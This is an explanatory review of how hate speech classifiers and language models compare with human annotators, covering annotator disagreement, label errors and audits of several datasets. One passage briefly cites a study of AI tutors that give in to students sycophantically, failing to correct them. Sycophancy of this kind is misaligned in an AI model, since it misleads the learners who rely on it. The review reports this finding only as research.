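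Counting how many annotators a model beats can be less misleading than comparing it with their average, which one very low score can pull down. In the paper's example, a model scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Ties cause a problem when one label is much more common than the other. On nine of the ten invented texts in the first section, the classifier does at least as well as each annotator, so its average *ρ* is 0.9. A program that labels everything "not hateful" also gets 0.9, since it ties with the annotator on most texts, either because it gives the same label or because the other two annotators disagree. The paper acknowledges this weakness and proposes giving more weight to texts whose majority label is rare. Most texts are harmless in hate speech detection, so passing the test without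 these weights would be little evidence that a classifier is as good as the annotators.

The paper also proves that a model gets a perfect *ρ* of 1 if it always predicts the majority label. To see why, take any text and any annotator. If the annotator voted with the majority, the model gave the same answer and they tie. If the annotator dissented, the majority answer has more supporters among the remaining people than the dissenting one, so the model wins. (When two labels have equally many votes, the model may pick either and the result still holds.)

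This is reasonable if dissent is mostly carelessness. But the paper warns that with hate speech, often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices that a text is offensive. That annotator would score lower than a model that repeats the majority's mistake. The paper suggests giving extra weight to texts that a single person flagged, or to annotators from minority groups, but researchers would have to choose the weights, and their choice could determine the result.

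At least one model passed the test on nine of the paper's ten datasets. The datasets include restaurant reviews, photographs of skin lesions and articles about climate change, but none is about toxicity or hate speech.

### Newer models on hate speech and abuse

In 2026, Omar and colleagues tested prompted models on hate speech and abuse data. Each prompt contained the dataset's guidelines. As the first section explained, they replace one human label per text with the model's and check whether agreement, measured by alpha, falls too far. Annotators don't all have to label the same texts, so the method also works for large crowdsourced datasets.

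One of the datasets, Measuring Hate Speech, has three severity levels and labels from 7,912 annotators. The annotators' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53, and a model could lower it to about 0.48 and still pass. None of the eleven models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed when prompted to reason step by step. All eleven passed with the same type of prompt on a set of restaurant reviews, where the task was to infer the customer's star rating.

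Results were better on ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse in conversations with chatbots, where human alpha was 0.72. Replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer left alpha almost unchanged, at 0.73. With the smallest Llama model, alpha fell to 0.48. A language model can therefore agree closely with one group of annotators who judge abuse and poorly with another who judge hate speech. The two tasks differ in their texts, annotators and scales, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

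A model can fail the test without being worse than people at judging hate speech. Its agreement with annotators may fall because it draws the line between two levels of severity in a different place, or because it catches a coded insult that most of them missed. Passing does not prove accuracy either, because errors that the model shares with the annotators do not count against it. To check whether passing is related to accuracy, Omar and colleagues used photographs of animals and vehicles, for which the correct answers are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. No comparable set of correct answers exists for most hate speech.

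They also looked at separate groups of annotators in DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of conversations with chatbots. All 123 annotators labelled every conversation, and their alpha was only 0.20. With their best prompts, four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups. The margins were small, and a model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models are worse at representing Latinx annotators in particular. The results still show that a model can pass against the whole pool but fail in a smaller group.

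None of these tests, or those in the original paper, repeat the Wikipedia experiment with a newer model. They use other texts, other annotators and a different measure, and the only past votes the models had to learn from were a few examples in some prompts. A fine-tuned transformer would probably do better than a model that counts character sequences on the same 8,000 comments, but we can't infer from the results on hate speech and abuse how many readers it would take to match it.

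### People who contradict themselves

Replacement tests don't measure how many people would object to a model's decision. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to estimate this in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. A platform must either keep or remove a comment, and everyone who reads the comment may have a view on that decision. But some of the disagreement in a dataset is only label noise, so Gordon and colleagues try to recover each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question repeatedly.

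They used Jigsaw's toxicity dataset, which has 1.8 million comments with four to ten annotators each. It also contains about 100,000 answers from people who rated the same comment more than once. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure how often people contradict themselves. Call this rate *r*. If a person departs from their primary label with probability *p* each time, two answers differ when exactly one of them is such a slip, so *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for the slip rate gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.
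2. Do this separately for comments with different levels of disagreement, because people are more likely to change their answer on a borderline comment than on an obvious one.
3. Correct the votes on each comment. If a share *q* of the annotators said "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*), limited to values between 0 and 1.
4. Draw ten primary labels for each comment at the corrected rates, and score the classifier's answer against each of them.

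Suppose six annotators call a comment toxic and four do not. On comments with about this split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of about 0.176. The corrected share who consider the comment toxic is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. The public is therefore a little less divided than the six-to-four vote, but about 35% of people would still settle on "not toxic". A classifier that flags the comment gets full credit under the majority label but about 65% under the corrected measure, which is the most any answer could get.

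Gordon and colleagues applied this to a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. Its scores fall sharply, by an amount that depends on how annotators' slips are estimated.

| Perfect predictor of the majority label | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scored against every vote as given | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
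| Scored after removing slips, estimated from repeated answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Scored after removing slips, estimated from similar annotators | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73 in the paper's summary starts from the best published model's score against majority labels, not from the perfect predictor's score of 1.

The perfect predictor flags every comment that a majority calls toxic, but its recall is only 0.49. About half of all settled "toxic" judgements therefore concern comments that most other people consider acceptable. A platform that follows the majority will leave up roughly half of what individual readers find toxic, even if its classifier is perfect.

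The perfect predictor's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, since a single yes-or-no answer can't agree with more people than the majority answer does. Gordon and colleagues describe its AUC of 0.73 as a limit too, but that is not quite right, because the predictor answers only yes or no, and a classifier with graded scores could rank the comments better.

They also tested a real classifier, a recurrent neural network of a type that was common before transformers. Its AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against individual people's labels, almost the same as the perfect predictor's 0.734. But its precision was much lower than the perfect predictor's, at 0.51 compared with 0.77. About half of the individual judgements on the comments it flagged were "not toxic", and a better classifier could avoid many of these disagreements. The nearly equal AUCs don't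 reflect this difference, just as a high AUC on hateful memes can accompany mediocre accuracy.

To check their method, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label, then tried to recover the resulting scores from one answer per person. The correction brought accuracy 27% closer to the target and AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained.

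### Predicting each person's answer

Many datasets contain no repeated answers. For these, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips with a model that predicts each annotator's votes. It uses singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems, which suggest films to a viewer based on the ratings of people with similar taste. The model starts from a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each comment. Most of its cells are empty. The model describes each annotator and each comment with a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining an annotator's list with a comment's list reproduces the known votes. Combining the lists in the same way predicts the missing votes. If two people have voted alike on many comments about politics, one person's vote on a new comment helps predict the other's.

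A perfect model of this kind would predict every primary label, so it would be wrong only where annotators had slipped. Real models also make mistakes of their own. On Jigsaw's data, the error rate averaged 0.22 on votes that the model had not been trained on, while repeated answers suggested a slip rate of only 0.12. Gordon and colleagues therefore use the error rate on the training votes, which was 0.16. They admit that this is unusual, but justify it because it is closer to the rate from repeated answers.

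The remaining gap explains why the perfect predictor reaches an AUC of 0.81 with this method and 0.73 with the other. If the model fails to predict someone's vote, the method treats the vote as a possible slip and removes some of the disagreement. As a result, someone who votes consistently but unlike anyone else looks careless. Gordon and colleagues point out that the method struggles with such people, although it handles disagreement between groups well.

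Predicting individual votes could also be useful in moderation, since a system could report who is likely to object to a comment instead of giving one score for everyone. This would be different from judging hate speech better than people do, because such a model succeeds when it reproduces each annotator's opinion, including opinions that other annotators consider wrong.

### What one person would score

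Gordon and colleagues do not report a human reader's AUC to compare with the 0.73, which sounds poor on its own. For accuracy, we can compare a typical person with the perfect predictor, which always gives the majority answer. Suppose that a share *s* of people, at least half, hold the more common view of a comment. The majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability *s*. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², because both may hold the common view or both the other one. This is never larger than *s*. On the comment that splits people 65 to 35, the majority answer agrees with 65% of them, while a typical person agrees with only 54.5% on average.

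The results for the ten invented texts from the first section are similar. The last column shows average agreement with each of annotators A, B and C, excluding each annotator's agreement with themselves.

| | Agreement with the majority label | Agreement with one annotator at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of the majority label | 100% | 87% |
| Reader D | 80% | 80% |
| A typical annotator | 87% | 73% |
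| Classifier | 70% | 70% |

The typical annotator's 87% in the first column is inflated by their own vote. Compared with one other person at a time, the same annotator scores 73%, only 3 points more than the classifier. The perfect predictor scores higher than all of them, and would even if every annotator had read every text with complete attention, because it never gives the minority answer.

A low score against individual people is therefore no evidence that human moderators would do better. If a moderator replaced the perfect predictor and followed their own opinion, more people would disagree with the decisions, on average. Similarly, a model that beats a typical person on this measure may only be giving answers closer to the common view. That can benefit a platform that wants decisions most of its users accept, but it does not show that the model recognises hate speech that people overlook.

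The case for scoring decisions against every person is that it describes what users experience. Under majority labels, a decision counts as completely correct even if 45% of readers reject it, so a company that looks only at those labels may launch a classifier that many of its users consider unreliable. The perfect predictor's score can be estimated from about 1,000 comments with several votes each, far fewer than it takes to train a good classifier, so a company can find out how contested a task is before paying for a full dataset. Disagreement does less damage on some tasks than on others. When the task was to choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word, the perfect predictor still agreed with people 99.7% of the time.

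Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure puts minorities at a disadvantage by giving each annotator one vote. If a slur targets a group that makes up 5% of the annotators, the other 95% largely determine the score. The annotators may also differ from the people who use the platform. Finally, the measure counts every disagreement as equally bad, although someone who hesitated between two answers may not mind getting the other one, and wrongly leaving up a threat is worse than wrongly removing a mild insult.

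A more basic objection is that when moderators have to apply a written policy, an annotator can get it wrong in the same way each time. Asking people twice exposes slips but not consistent misunderstandings. Someone who doesn't know that a phrase is a coded slur will call it harmless both times, and the method will count that answer as a stable opinion that the classifier should match.

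## How wrong labels change the comparison

When a reference label is wrong, a benchmark can count a right answer as a mistake. *HateXScore* (2026) gives an example from Latent Hatred, an implicit hate speech dataset, in which the post "hate white people." is labeled "non-hateful", probably through an oversight. Such errors lower almost everyone's score, but some more than others, and sometimes they put the less accurate side ahead.

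### Three readers who are right 80% of the time

Suppose that every text has one right answer, hateful or not hateful, and that each reader gives it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The reference label is the majority answer of three of these readers. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the label is right 89.6% of the time.

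Now let someone who had no part in the label answer the same texts. If their true accuracy is *a* and the label's is *q*, they can expect a score of

*a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*).

The second term is there because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

| | True accuracy | Score against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 89.6% |
| Good classifier | 90% | 81.7% |
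| Fresh reader | 80% | 73.8% |
| One of the three readers behind the label | 80% | 84.0% |

The reader in the last row loses a point only when the other two readers outvote them, which happens 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 16% of the time. This reader outscores a classifier that makes half as many mistakes. The classifier would need a true accuracy of 92.9% to match the reader's score. Wulczyn and colleagues avoided this problem in their Wikipedia experiment by scoring each person only against other people's votes.

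Independent label errors do not change the ranking of people and classifiers that had no part in the labels, but they multiply every gap by 2*q* − 1. Here that factor is 0.79, so the good classifier's true lead of 10 points over a fresh reader appears as 7.9. If all label errors were independent, a published lead over fresh readers would understate the model's real advantage.

### Mistakes that the classifier has learned

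A fine-tuned classifier's mistakes are rarely independent of mistakes in the test labels, because it learned from the same annotators or similar ones. If those annotators don't recognise a coded slur, the classifier learns to treat texts containing it as harmless, and that answer counts as correct on the test.

In a set of 1,000 texts with the same share of wrong labels as before, 104 labels would be wrong, so a reader who is always right would score 89.6%. If a classifier is wrong on 150 texts, but the label is also wrong on 90 of them, those 90 mistakes count as correct answers. The classifier loses points only for its other 60 mistakes and for the 14 wrong labels it did not repeat, so it scores 92.6%. It is right on only 85% of the texts but scores 3 points higher than the perfect reader. A classifier will outscore a perfect reader whenever it repeats more of the label errors than it adds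 of its own.

Measuring this effect in real data requires better labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, produced some for a different task, deciding whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They had four language models label 640 examples from four datasets. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the authors re-read the example without seeing either answer. With the corrected labels, DeBERTa-v3, a fine-tuned classifier, fell from second to eighth among nine models, and its AUC dropped from 0.84 to 0.80. GPT-4, which was only prompted, rose from third to first, and its AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93.

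GPT-4's score rose partly because the study allowed a label to change only where the language models had disagreed with it. But the drop in DeBERTa's score suggests that it had matched some labels that careful readers later rejected. A second fine-tuned classifier, which had also been trained on a related task, lost only 0.02.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that classifiers learn stereotypes about social groups. The study doesn't assume a correct label for any text, so it is evidence that classifiers share a bias with people, but it can't be used to count how many labels are wrong.

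A classifier with a high AUC can still have such a bias. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, trained toxicity classifiers on about 46,000 comments labeled by people and 879,000 labeled by networks that imitated people imperfectly. The best classifiers reached an AUC of 94.9%. The researchers then paired harmless comments so that only one in each pair mentioned a group, such as a religion or a gender. The classifiers scored that comment as more toxic about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier. Training on the human labels alone barely reduced the bias. If hurried annotators also mark harmless comments as toxic because they mention a group, a benchmark built on their labels will count some of the classifiers' false positives as correct.

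### Certifying a model as superhuman

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, tried to decide whether a model is better than its annotators without any better labels. Their method compares two limits:

1. The average annotator's true accuracy can't be higher than the square root of the average agreement between annotators. This holds as long as one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. In the worked example, two readers agree on 68% of texts, which gives a limit of 82.5%, slightly above their true 80%.
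2. The model's true accuracy can't be lower than its score against the combined label. This holds if, on texts with a wrong label, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the error.

If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model SemBERT scored 91.9%, while the annotators' upper limit was 90.4%. Xu and colleagues calculated with more than 99.9% confidence that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator.

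The condition for the model's limit fails when annotators make the same errors. Suppose that 30% of texts contain a coded insult that only one of three annotators recognises, and that all three are right about the rest. The average annotator is then right on 80% of texts, but the majority label is right on only 70%. A classifier that always predicts the majority label is also right on 70%, but it scores 100% against that label. The annotators' limit is 89.4%, so the classifier would count as superhuman under this method even though it is worse than the average annotator.

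Xu and colleagues checked their two conditions on pictures of coloured shapes, where workers had to find the most common colour or shape, and both conditions held. They advise anyone using the method on another task to check the conditions on a small set of texts with known answers. For hate speech, the people who supply those answers would have to recognise the insults that the original annotators missed.

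### Why annotators' agreement is not a ceiling

A model can agree with annotators more often than annotators agree with each other, although many researchers believe otherwise. In the worked example, a perfect classifier would match each reader on 80% of texts, while two readers match each other on 68%.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to test the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. In the simplest simulation, each "text" is a single number *x* drawn from a bell curve. An annotator answers yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), so the answer is almost always yes when *x* is very high, almost always no when it is very low, and equally likely to be either at zero. Two simulated annotators both label the same 100 test texts, and each labels half of the 1,000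 training texts. A logistic regression trained on the training labels then labels the test texts.

Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against each annotator averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The model had no extra information, but it always gave the more likely answer for a given *x*, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the other one. Both simulated annotators follow the same formula, so they could also represent one person labeling the test twice. A model can therefore agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves.

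Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They let the annotators differ in how readily they say yes, made them more consistent, gave them a second clue that the model could not see, and made some models answer at random in proportion to their confidence. The model was still ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. Seven of the eight exceptions involved models that answered partly at random. The model was also ahead in the combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, which had a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, a small difference between them, and a minor clue hidden from the model.

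Differences of opinion among annotators increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator's view than the annotators' views were to each other. The clue hidden from the model reduced its lead. In real texts, such a clue might be the history of a phrase or the relationship between two users. The simulations can't show how much of this information a particular classifier lacks.

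### Re-reading the disagreements

The most direct way to find out whether the classifier or the human label was right is to reread the texts on which they disagree. Yang did this in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) for Measuring Hate Speech, one of the datasets on which Omar and colleagues later tested prompted models. Yang used the language model NV-Embed-v2 to convert each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a logistic regression on the embeddings. The classifier matched 94.14% of the test labels. Yang then read a random sample of the 5.86% it didn't match and agreed with the classifier 70% of the time. Yang concludes that machines make fewer mistakes than humans.

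If all the labels that the classifier matched are right, the true accuracies are easy to calculate:

- Classifier: 94.14% + 0.70 × 5.86% = 98.2%
- Human labels: 94.14% + 0.30 × 5.86% = 95.9%

Yang re-read only the disagreements, so nobody checked the assumption behind these figures, which is that the label is right whenever the classifier agrees with it. The classifier's lead of 2.3 points doesn't depend on this assumption, because when the classifier and the label agree, they are either both right or both wrong. But the two accuracies do. If 10% of the agreed labels were wrong, the classifier would be right on 88.8% of texts and the labels on 86.5%, and a moderator who is right on 92% would beat both. The re-reading can support the claim that the classifier is more accurate than these labels, but not that it is 98% accurate or better than other people.

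The lead depends on the 70% figure, and Yang does not report how many texts it is based on. With 100 texts, the 95% interval would run from 61% to 79%. With 20, it would run from 50% to 90%, and 50% would mean no lead. Yang also does not say how many people re-read the texts or whether they knew which answer came from the classifier. Someone who knows may judge a fluent model more leniently or more strictly.

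It is also unclear what the classifier predicted. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, and the one about hate speech allowed three answers, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the same data. They also marked which groups a comment targeted. Yang does not explain how these answers became one yes-or-no label. Yang also analyses the disagreements using the label for comments that target Black people, but identifying a comment's target is a different task from judging whether it is hateful.

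Yang found that the classifier did better than people on long comments but worse on short ones with obvious racial slurs. A moderator would be unlikely to miss those slurs, and a platform might consider missing them worse than the mistakes people made on long comments.

### 135,556 rows, 50,070 comments

Yang describes Measuring Hate Speech as a set of 135,556 annotated comments. *Rating the Raters* reports 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, and *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) also reports about 50,000 comments, with an average of about four annotators each. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the dataset, explains why comments were annotated more than once. To estimate each annotator's perspective, the dataset's creators linked the work of more than 11,000 annotators, which requires different people to read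 the same comments. Seventy comments have more than 200 annotations each.

A row in the dataset is therefore one person's reading of one comment, and the average comment must appear in at least 2.7 rows. If Yang divided the rows at random, many comments ended up in both the training and the test data. For example, if a fifth of the rows went into the test data, a test comment with two other rows would have a 96% chance of also being in the training data. The classifier could then have learned other people's answers to the same comments it was tested on. Yang does not say whether the split kept all the rows for a comment together.

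If the same comments are in both the training and test data, the classifier could do worse on new comments even though its accuracy was similar on the two parts (93.8% in training and 94.1% in the test). The effect may be small, because a logistic regression can't memorise much. Dividing the data by comment, so that no comment is in both parts, would settle the question.

If each repeated row is a single vote, Yang compared one crowd worker at a time with a classifier that had learned from thousands of them. Pooling votes is enough to produce a result like Yang's. In the worked example, all four readers are equally good, yet the majority of three disagrees with the fourth on 26% of texts and is right on 68% of those. Yang's disagreements are much rarer, so the example doesn't represent this dataset. But to claim that the classifier is better than people, Yang would also have to compare it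 with the majority vote on each comment.

### The hundred largest conflicts

In *Which one is more toxic?*, Das, Saha and Das (2022) report an even more lopsided result from a 2022 Jigsaw competition in which models had to decide which of two comments is more toxic. Of the pairs on which their best single model contradicted the label, they re-read the 100 with the largest difference between the model's two scores. They judged that the annotators were wrong on 68 pairs, that the model was wrong on 3, and that the two comments were equally toxic in the other 29.

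These are the conflicts in which the model was most certain, and they are a tiny part of the total. The model matched about 61% of the labels on roughly 30,000 pairs, which leaves more than 11,000 conflicts. Checking the largest conflicts is a good way to find slips, since a wrong click on an obvious pair produces a very large one. Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern in their factual consistency data. When the language models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time, and it was wrong less often when the models were less confident.

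In Nahum and colleagues' study, the models disagreed with 28% of the original labels, averaged over the four datasets, and experts found 13% of all labels to be wrong. The experts therefore sided with the models in less than half of the disagreements. By the same calculation as for Yang, the original labels were right on about 87% of examples and the models on about 85%. If Das and colleagues had re-read 100 randomly chosen conflicts, their result might also have been much closer to an even split.

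A wrong label is also hard to define here, because Jigsaw's raters had to pick one comment in every pair by their own notion of toxicity, even when the two seemed equal. On the 29 tied pairs, any label is arbitrary, and a model can match it only by luck or by learning the raters' habits. Das and colleagues do not say whether they hid the model's answers from the people who re-read the pairs.

### Two audits of HateXplain

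HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a classifier that learns to focus on the words annotators highlighted as reasons for their label. The classifier matched 69.6% of the test labels, with a macro-F1 of 0.682. Two researchers re-read 597 of the disagreements and judged 335 of the labels problematic. After they removed those 335 posts, accuracy rose to 81.4% and macro-F1 to 0.796.

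The rise in accuracy is weak evidence about the labels, because removing posts that a classifier got wrong always improves its score. Deleting any 335 of the classifier's errors at random from the test set of about 2,015 posts would raise its accuracy to about 83%. The more useful finding is that the researchers questioned 335 of the disputed labels, or 56%, though they acknowledge that some of these may be legitimate differences of opinion.

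Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, instead selected test posts from Twitter on which HateXplain's three annotators had not all agreed. They found 76 that were still online and read each one together with other posts by the same user. They changed 37 of the 76 labels, which they report as an error rate of 48.7%.

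This figure applies only to contested posts, and the relabelling task differed from the original one. The original annotators saw only the post and used their own judgement, while Xiao and colleagues applied the United Nations definition and could look up the writer. A post that looks like a joke may look different next to two others by the same person. The team's agreement before discussion was only 0.52 (alpha), so another three people would probably have changed a different set of labels. In this audit, a label counts as wrong if it no longer seems right with more information, and a classifier that reads only the post can't be expected to match the new label.

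### German newspaper comments

The most informative audit of hate speech labels includes some texts that nobody had disputed. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with other systems on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. Professional moderators and other experts had labelled the comments following written guidelines.

Weber and colleagues first had four people who knew the guidelines re-read a sample of 91 comments. All four agreed on 51 comments, and they rejected the label on 5 of those. Weber and colleagues project 78 to 96 wrong labels in the whole test set, but the sample is too small for such a narrow range. Five out of 91 gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%, or 30 to 200 comments in the test set.

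GPT-4o, with four examples in its prompt, gave the same answer as the re-readers on all 51 comments on which they agreed. It therefore disagreed with the 5 wrong labels and agreed with the 46 correct ones. This is some evidence that the model and the annotators share few obvious mistakes, though with no shared mistakes in those 46 comments, the true rate could still be as high as 6.5%. This result doesn't cover the other 40 comments, on which the re-readers were divided. Each re-reader marked between 18 and 45 of the 91 comments as lacking enough context to judge.

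For a larger correction, the researchers ran GPT-4o three times without examples and took its most common answer, which differed from 313 usable labels. Three annotators re-read these comments independently and blind. Their majority overturned 201 of the labels (64%), changing 137 from harmless to hateful and 64 from hateful to harmless. If the labels that matched GPT-4o's answers are also right, GPT-4o was correct on 93.0% of comments and the original labels on 87.4%.

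This is better evidence for a model than Yang's, because the number of texts is known, the re-readers were blind and the guidelines were the same. But the new labels are also uncertain. The re-readers split two to one on 94 of the 201 changes, and a majority of three can easily be wrong, as the worked example illustrates. The original annotators, who labelled a large dataset, may also have spent less time on each comment than the re-readers, who had only a few hundred to read.

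Weber and colleagues warn that their correction favours GPT-4o, since only its disagreements could change a label. If the fine-tuned classifier in the comparison answered correctly where GPT-4o matched a wrong label, the classifier would still be marked wrong. GPT-4o also answered all the comments again after the correction, so the published improvement reflects both better labels and different answers. With four examples in the prompt, it flagged 450 comments in its first run on the old labels and 655 in its first run on the new ones.

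The fine-tuned classifier was a German version of BERT, an early transformer, trained on comments from the same dataset. Its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 70.3% when measured against the corrected labels, still far below the original labels' accuracy of 87.4%. Its developers had chosen a threshold that catches most hateful comments and raises many false alarms, so another threshold would have given a higher accuracy. But the correction is not evidence that this classifier was better than the people who labelled its training data.

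### Checking texts that nobody disputed

Audits in other fields show how much the procedure matters. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two researchers re-read cases in which two language models had to detect invented facts. The researchers saw the original label and both models' answers and reasons. If they still disagreed after discussion, they took a vote of five labels: the original, the two models' and their own two. Whenever the models agreed with each other, their answer won this vote with at least three of the five votes. A reference label that a model helped to choose can't be used to test that model, because the model's own vote inflates its score, just as an annotator's does.

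*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two AI judges to assess whether AI tutors gave in to students instead of correcting them. The researchers then re-read all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. They changed the label on 10 of those 100. Two judges can therefore agree and still be wrong fairly often, at least when both are AI models and the task is subtle. The researchers corrected only the cases they re-read, so if the sample is typical, about a tenth of the other cases on which the judges agreed still have the wrong label.

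*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), a study of AI models that judge other models' answers, comes closest to a sound procedure. In a subset of 990 items, blinded people re-read every label that either GPT-6 or the cheap judging model JEV disputed, along with a control sample of undisputed items. Li and colleagues chose the main outcome of this re-reading before they saw the data, so they could not pick the most favourable figure afterwards. None of the audits of hate speech labels described here is comparable.

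### A better design

A study of hate speech could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Write down the rule for what counts as hateful. Fix the classifier and its threshold before the test.
2. Draw 5,000 comments at random, and make sure that none of them appears anywhere in the training data, even with another person's label.
3. Have people who did not help make the training labels judge the comments by the same rule. Their answers are the human side of the comparison.
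4. Select every comment on which the classifier and the human reader disagree, and an equally large random sample of those on which they agree.
5. Shuffle the two groups together and give them to several new readers, who see neither answer and work alone. They should know the coded terms in use, and some should belong to the groups under attack. Let them answer "unclear", and report the result with those comments counted each way.
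6. Weight the results by the size of each group. If *D* is the share of disagreements, *g* the share of those that the classifier wins and *w* the share of agreed answers that are wrong, the classifier's accuracy is (1 − *D*)(1 − *w*) + *Dg*. For the human readers, replace *g* with 1 − *g*.

Suppose that the two sides disagree on 300 comments, that the classifier is right on 210 of them, and that the new readers reject 9 of 300 agreed answers. Then *D* is 0.06, *g* is 0.70 and *w* is 0.03. The classifier's accuracy is 95.4% and the human readers' is 93.0%. The classifier's lead of 2.4 points has a margin of error of about 0.7, so it would be real by the new readers' standard. The two accuracies are less certain, each with a margin of about 2 points, because they depend on only nine errors in the agreed sample.

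Those nine errors correspond to about 141 among all 4,700 agreed comments. The classifier makes only 90 mistakes that the human readers avoid, so most of its errors in this example are ones that people make too. Re-reading only the disagreements would find none of these shared errors.

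## Comparisons judged by experts or editors

Re-reading starts from existing labels, but researchers can also have experts label every text and then score models and other people against those labels. The people being scored then have no part in setting the reference labels. In studies of biased wording, corrections by Wikipedia's editors have served as the reference instead. In both cases, the result depends on how reliable the experts' or editors' judgments are.

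### Five groups of annotators and one model

In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) scored five groups of people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 494 comments. Readers of two large Swiss newspapers had written the comments in German, and the newspapers' moderators had hidden or deleted some of them.

The groups were three trained research assistants, 107 activist volunteers from a women's rights organisation, 53 crowd workers from Prolific, 17 crowd workers from Appen, and 24 citizen scientists (members of the public who had joined a research challenge). At least three people from each group read each comment, and the majority of three counted as the group's answer, so the human scores describe small panels rather than single readers. GPT-4o-mini also answered three times, and its most common answer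 counted.

Annotators first decided whether a comment was harmful and, if so, whether it was hate speech or merely toxic. "I hate you", for example, would be toxic. The reference labels came from three experts, all co-authors of the study, one of whom had long experience with marginalised groups. Each expert labelled the comments alone, and then the three discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The final set had 144 hateful, 94 toxic and 256 harmless comments.

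On the first question, whether a comment was harmful, the research assistants had an F1 of 0.84. The model's F1 of 0.79 equalled or beat those of the other four groups. When the task was to separate hate speech, toxic speech and harmless comments, the research assistants scored 0.71 and the model 0.65, again ahead of the other four. The three research assistants were the only annotators of the 204 with training.

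GPT-4o-mini found 226 of the 238 harmful comments (a recall of 0.95), but it also flagged 106 of the 256 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.68. The human groups tended to flag fewer comments, with higher precision. The activists had the highest precision of the five groups and the lowest recall. A newspaper might prefer the model's answers to the activists' as a first filter before human review, but the activists' answers for deleting comments automatically. F1 gives precision and recall the same weight, so it isn't enough to choose between them for a particular use.

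The research assistants' lead of 5 points is probably real, but it isn't much larger than the sampling error, which is about 3.5 points either way for an accuracy near 80% on 494 comments. There were only three research assistants, and another three might have done worse. If the experts' team trained them, they may have learned how these experts read borderline comments, an advantage that a well-trained moderator from elsewhere wouldn't have.

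### What each group's labels did to the model

Umansky and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini separately on each group's labels for the same 100 or 250 comments, so only the labels differed. The scores below are for the harmful-or-not question after training on 250 comments, and are calculated from the error counts in the study's supplement. The experts considered 48% of the comments harmful.

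| Source of the training labels | Agreement within the group (alpha) | Share of comments the model flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | – | 67% | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Research assistants | 0.51 | 48% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Prolific workers | 0.39 | 43% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Citizen scientists | 0.34 | 51% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Activists | 0.46 | 31% | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
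| Appen workers | 0.08 | 43% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning improved the model only when the labels came from the research assistants, who were also the only group that had outscored the unmodified model. Using 100 of their labels instead of 250 gave an F1 of 0.78, which was no improvement over the unmodified model.

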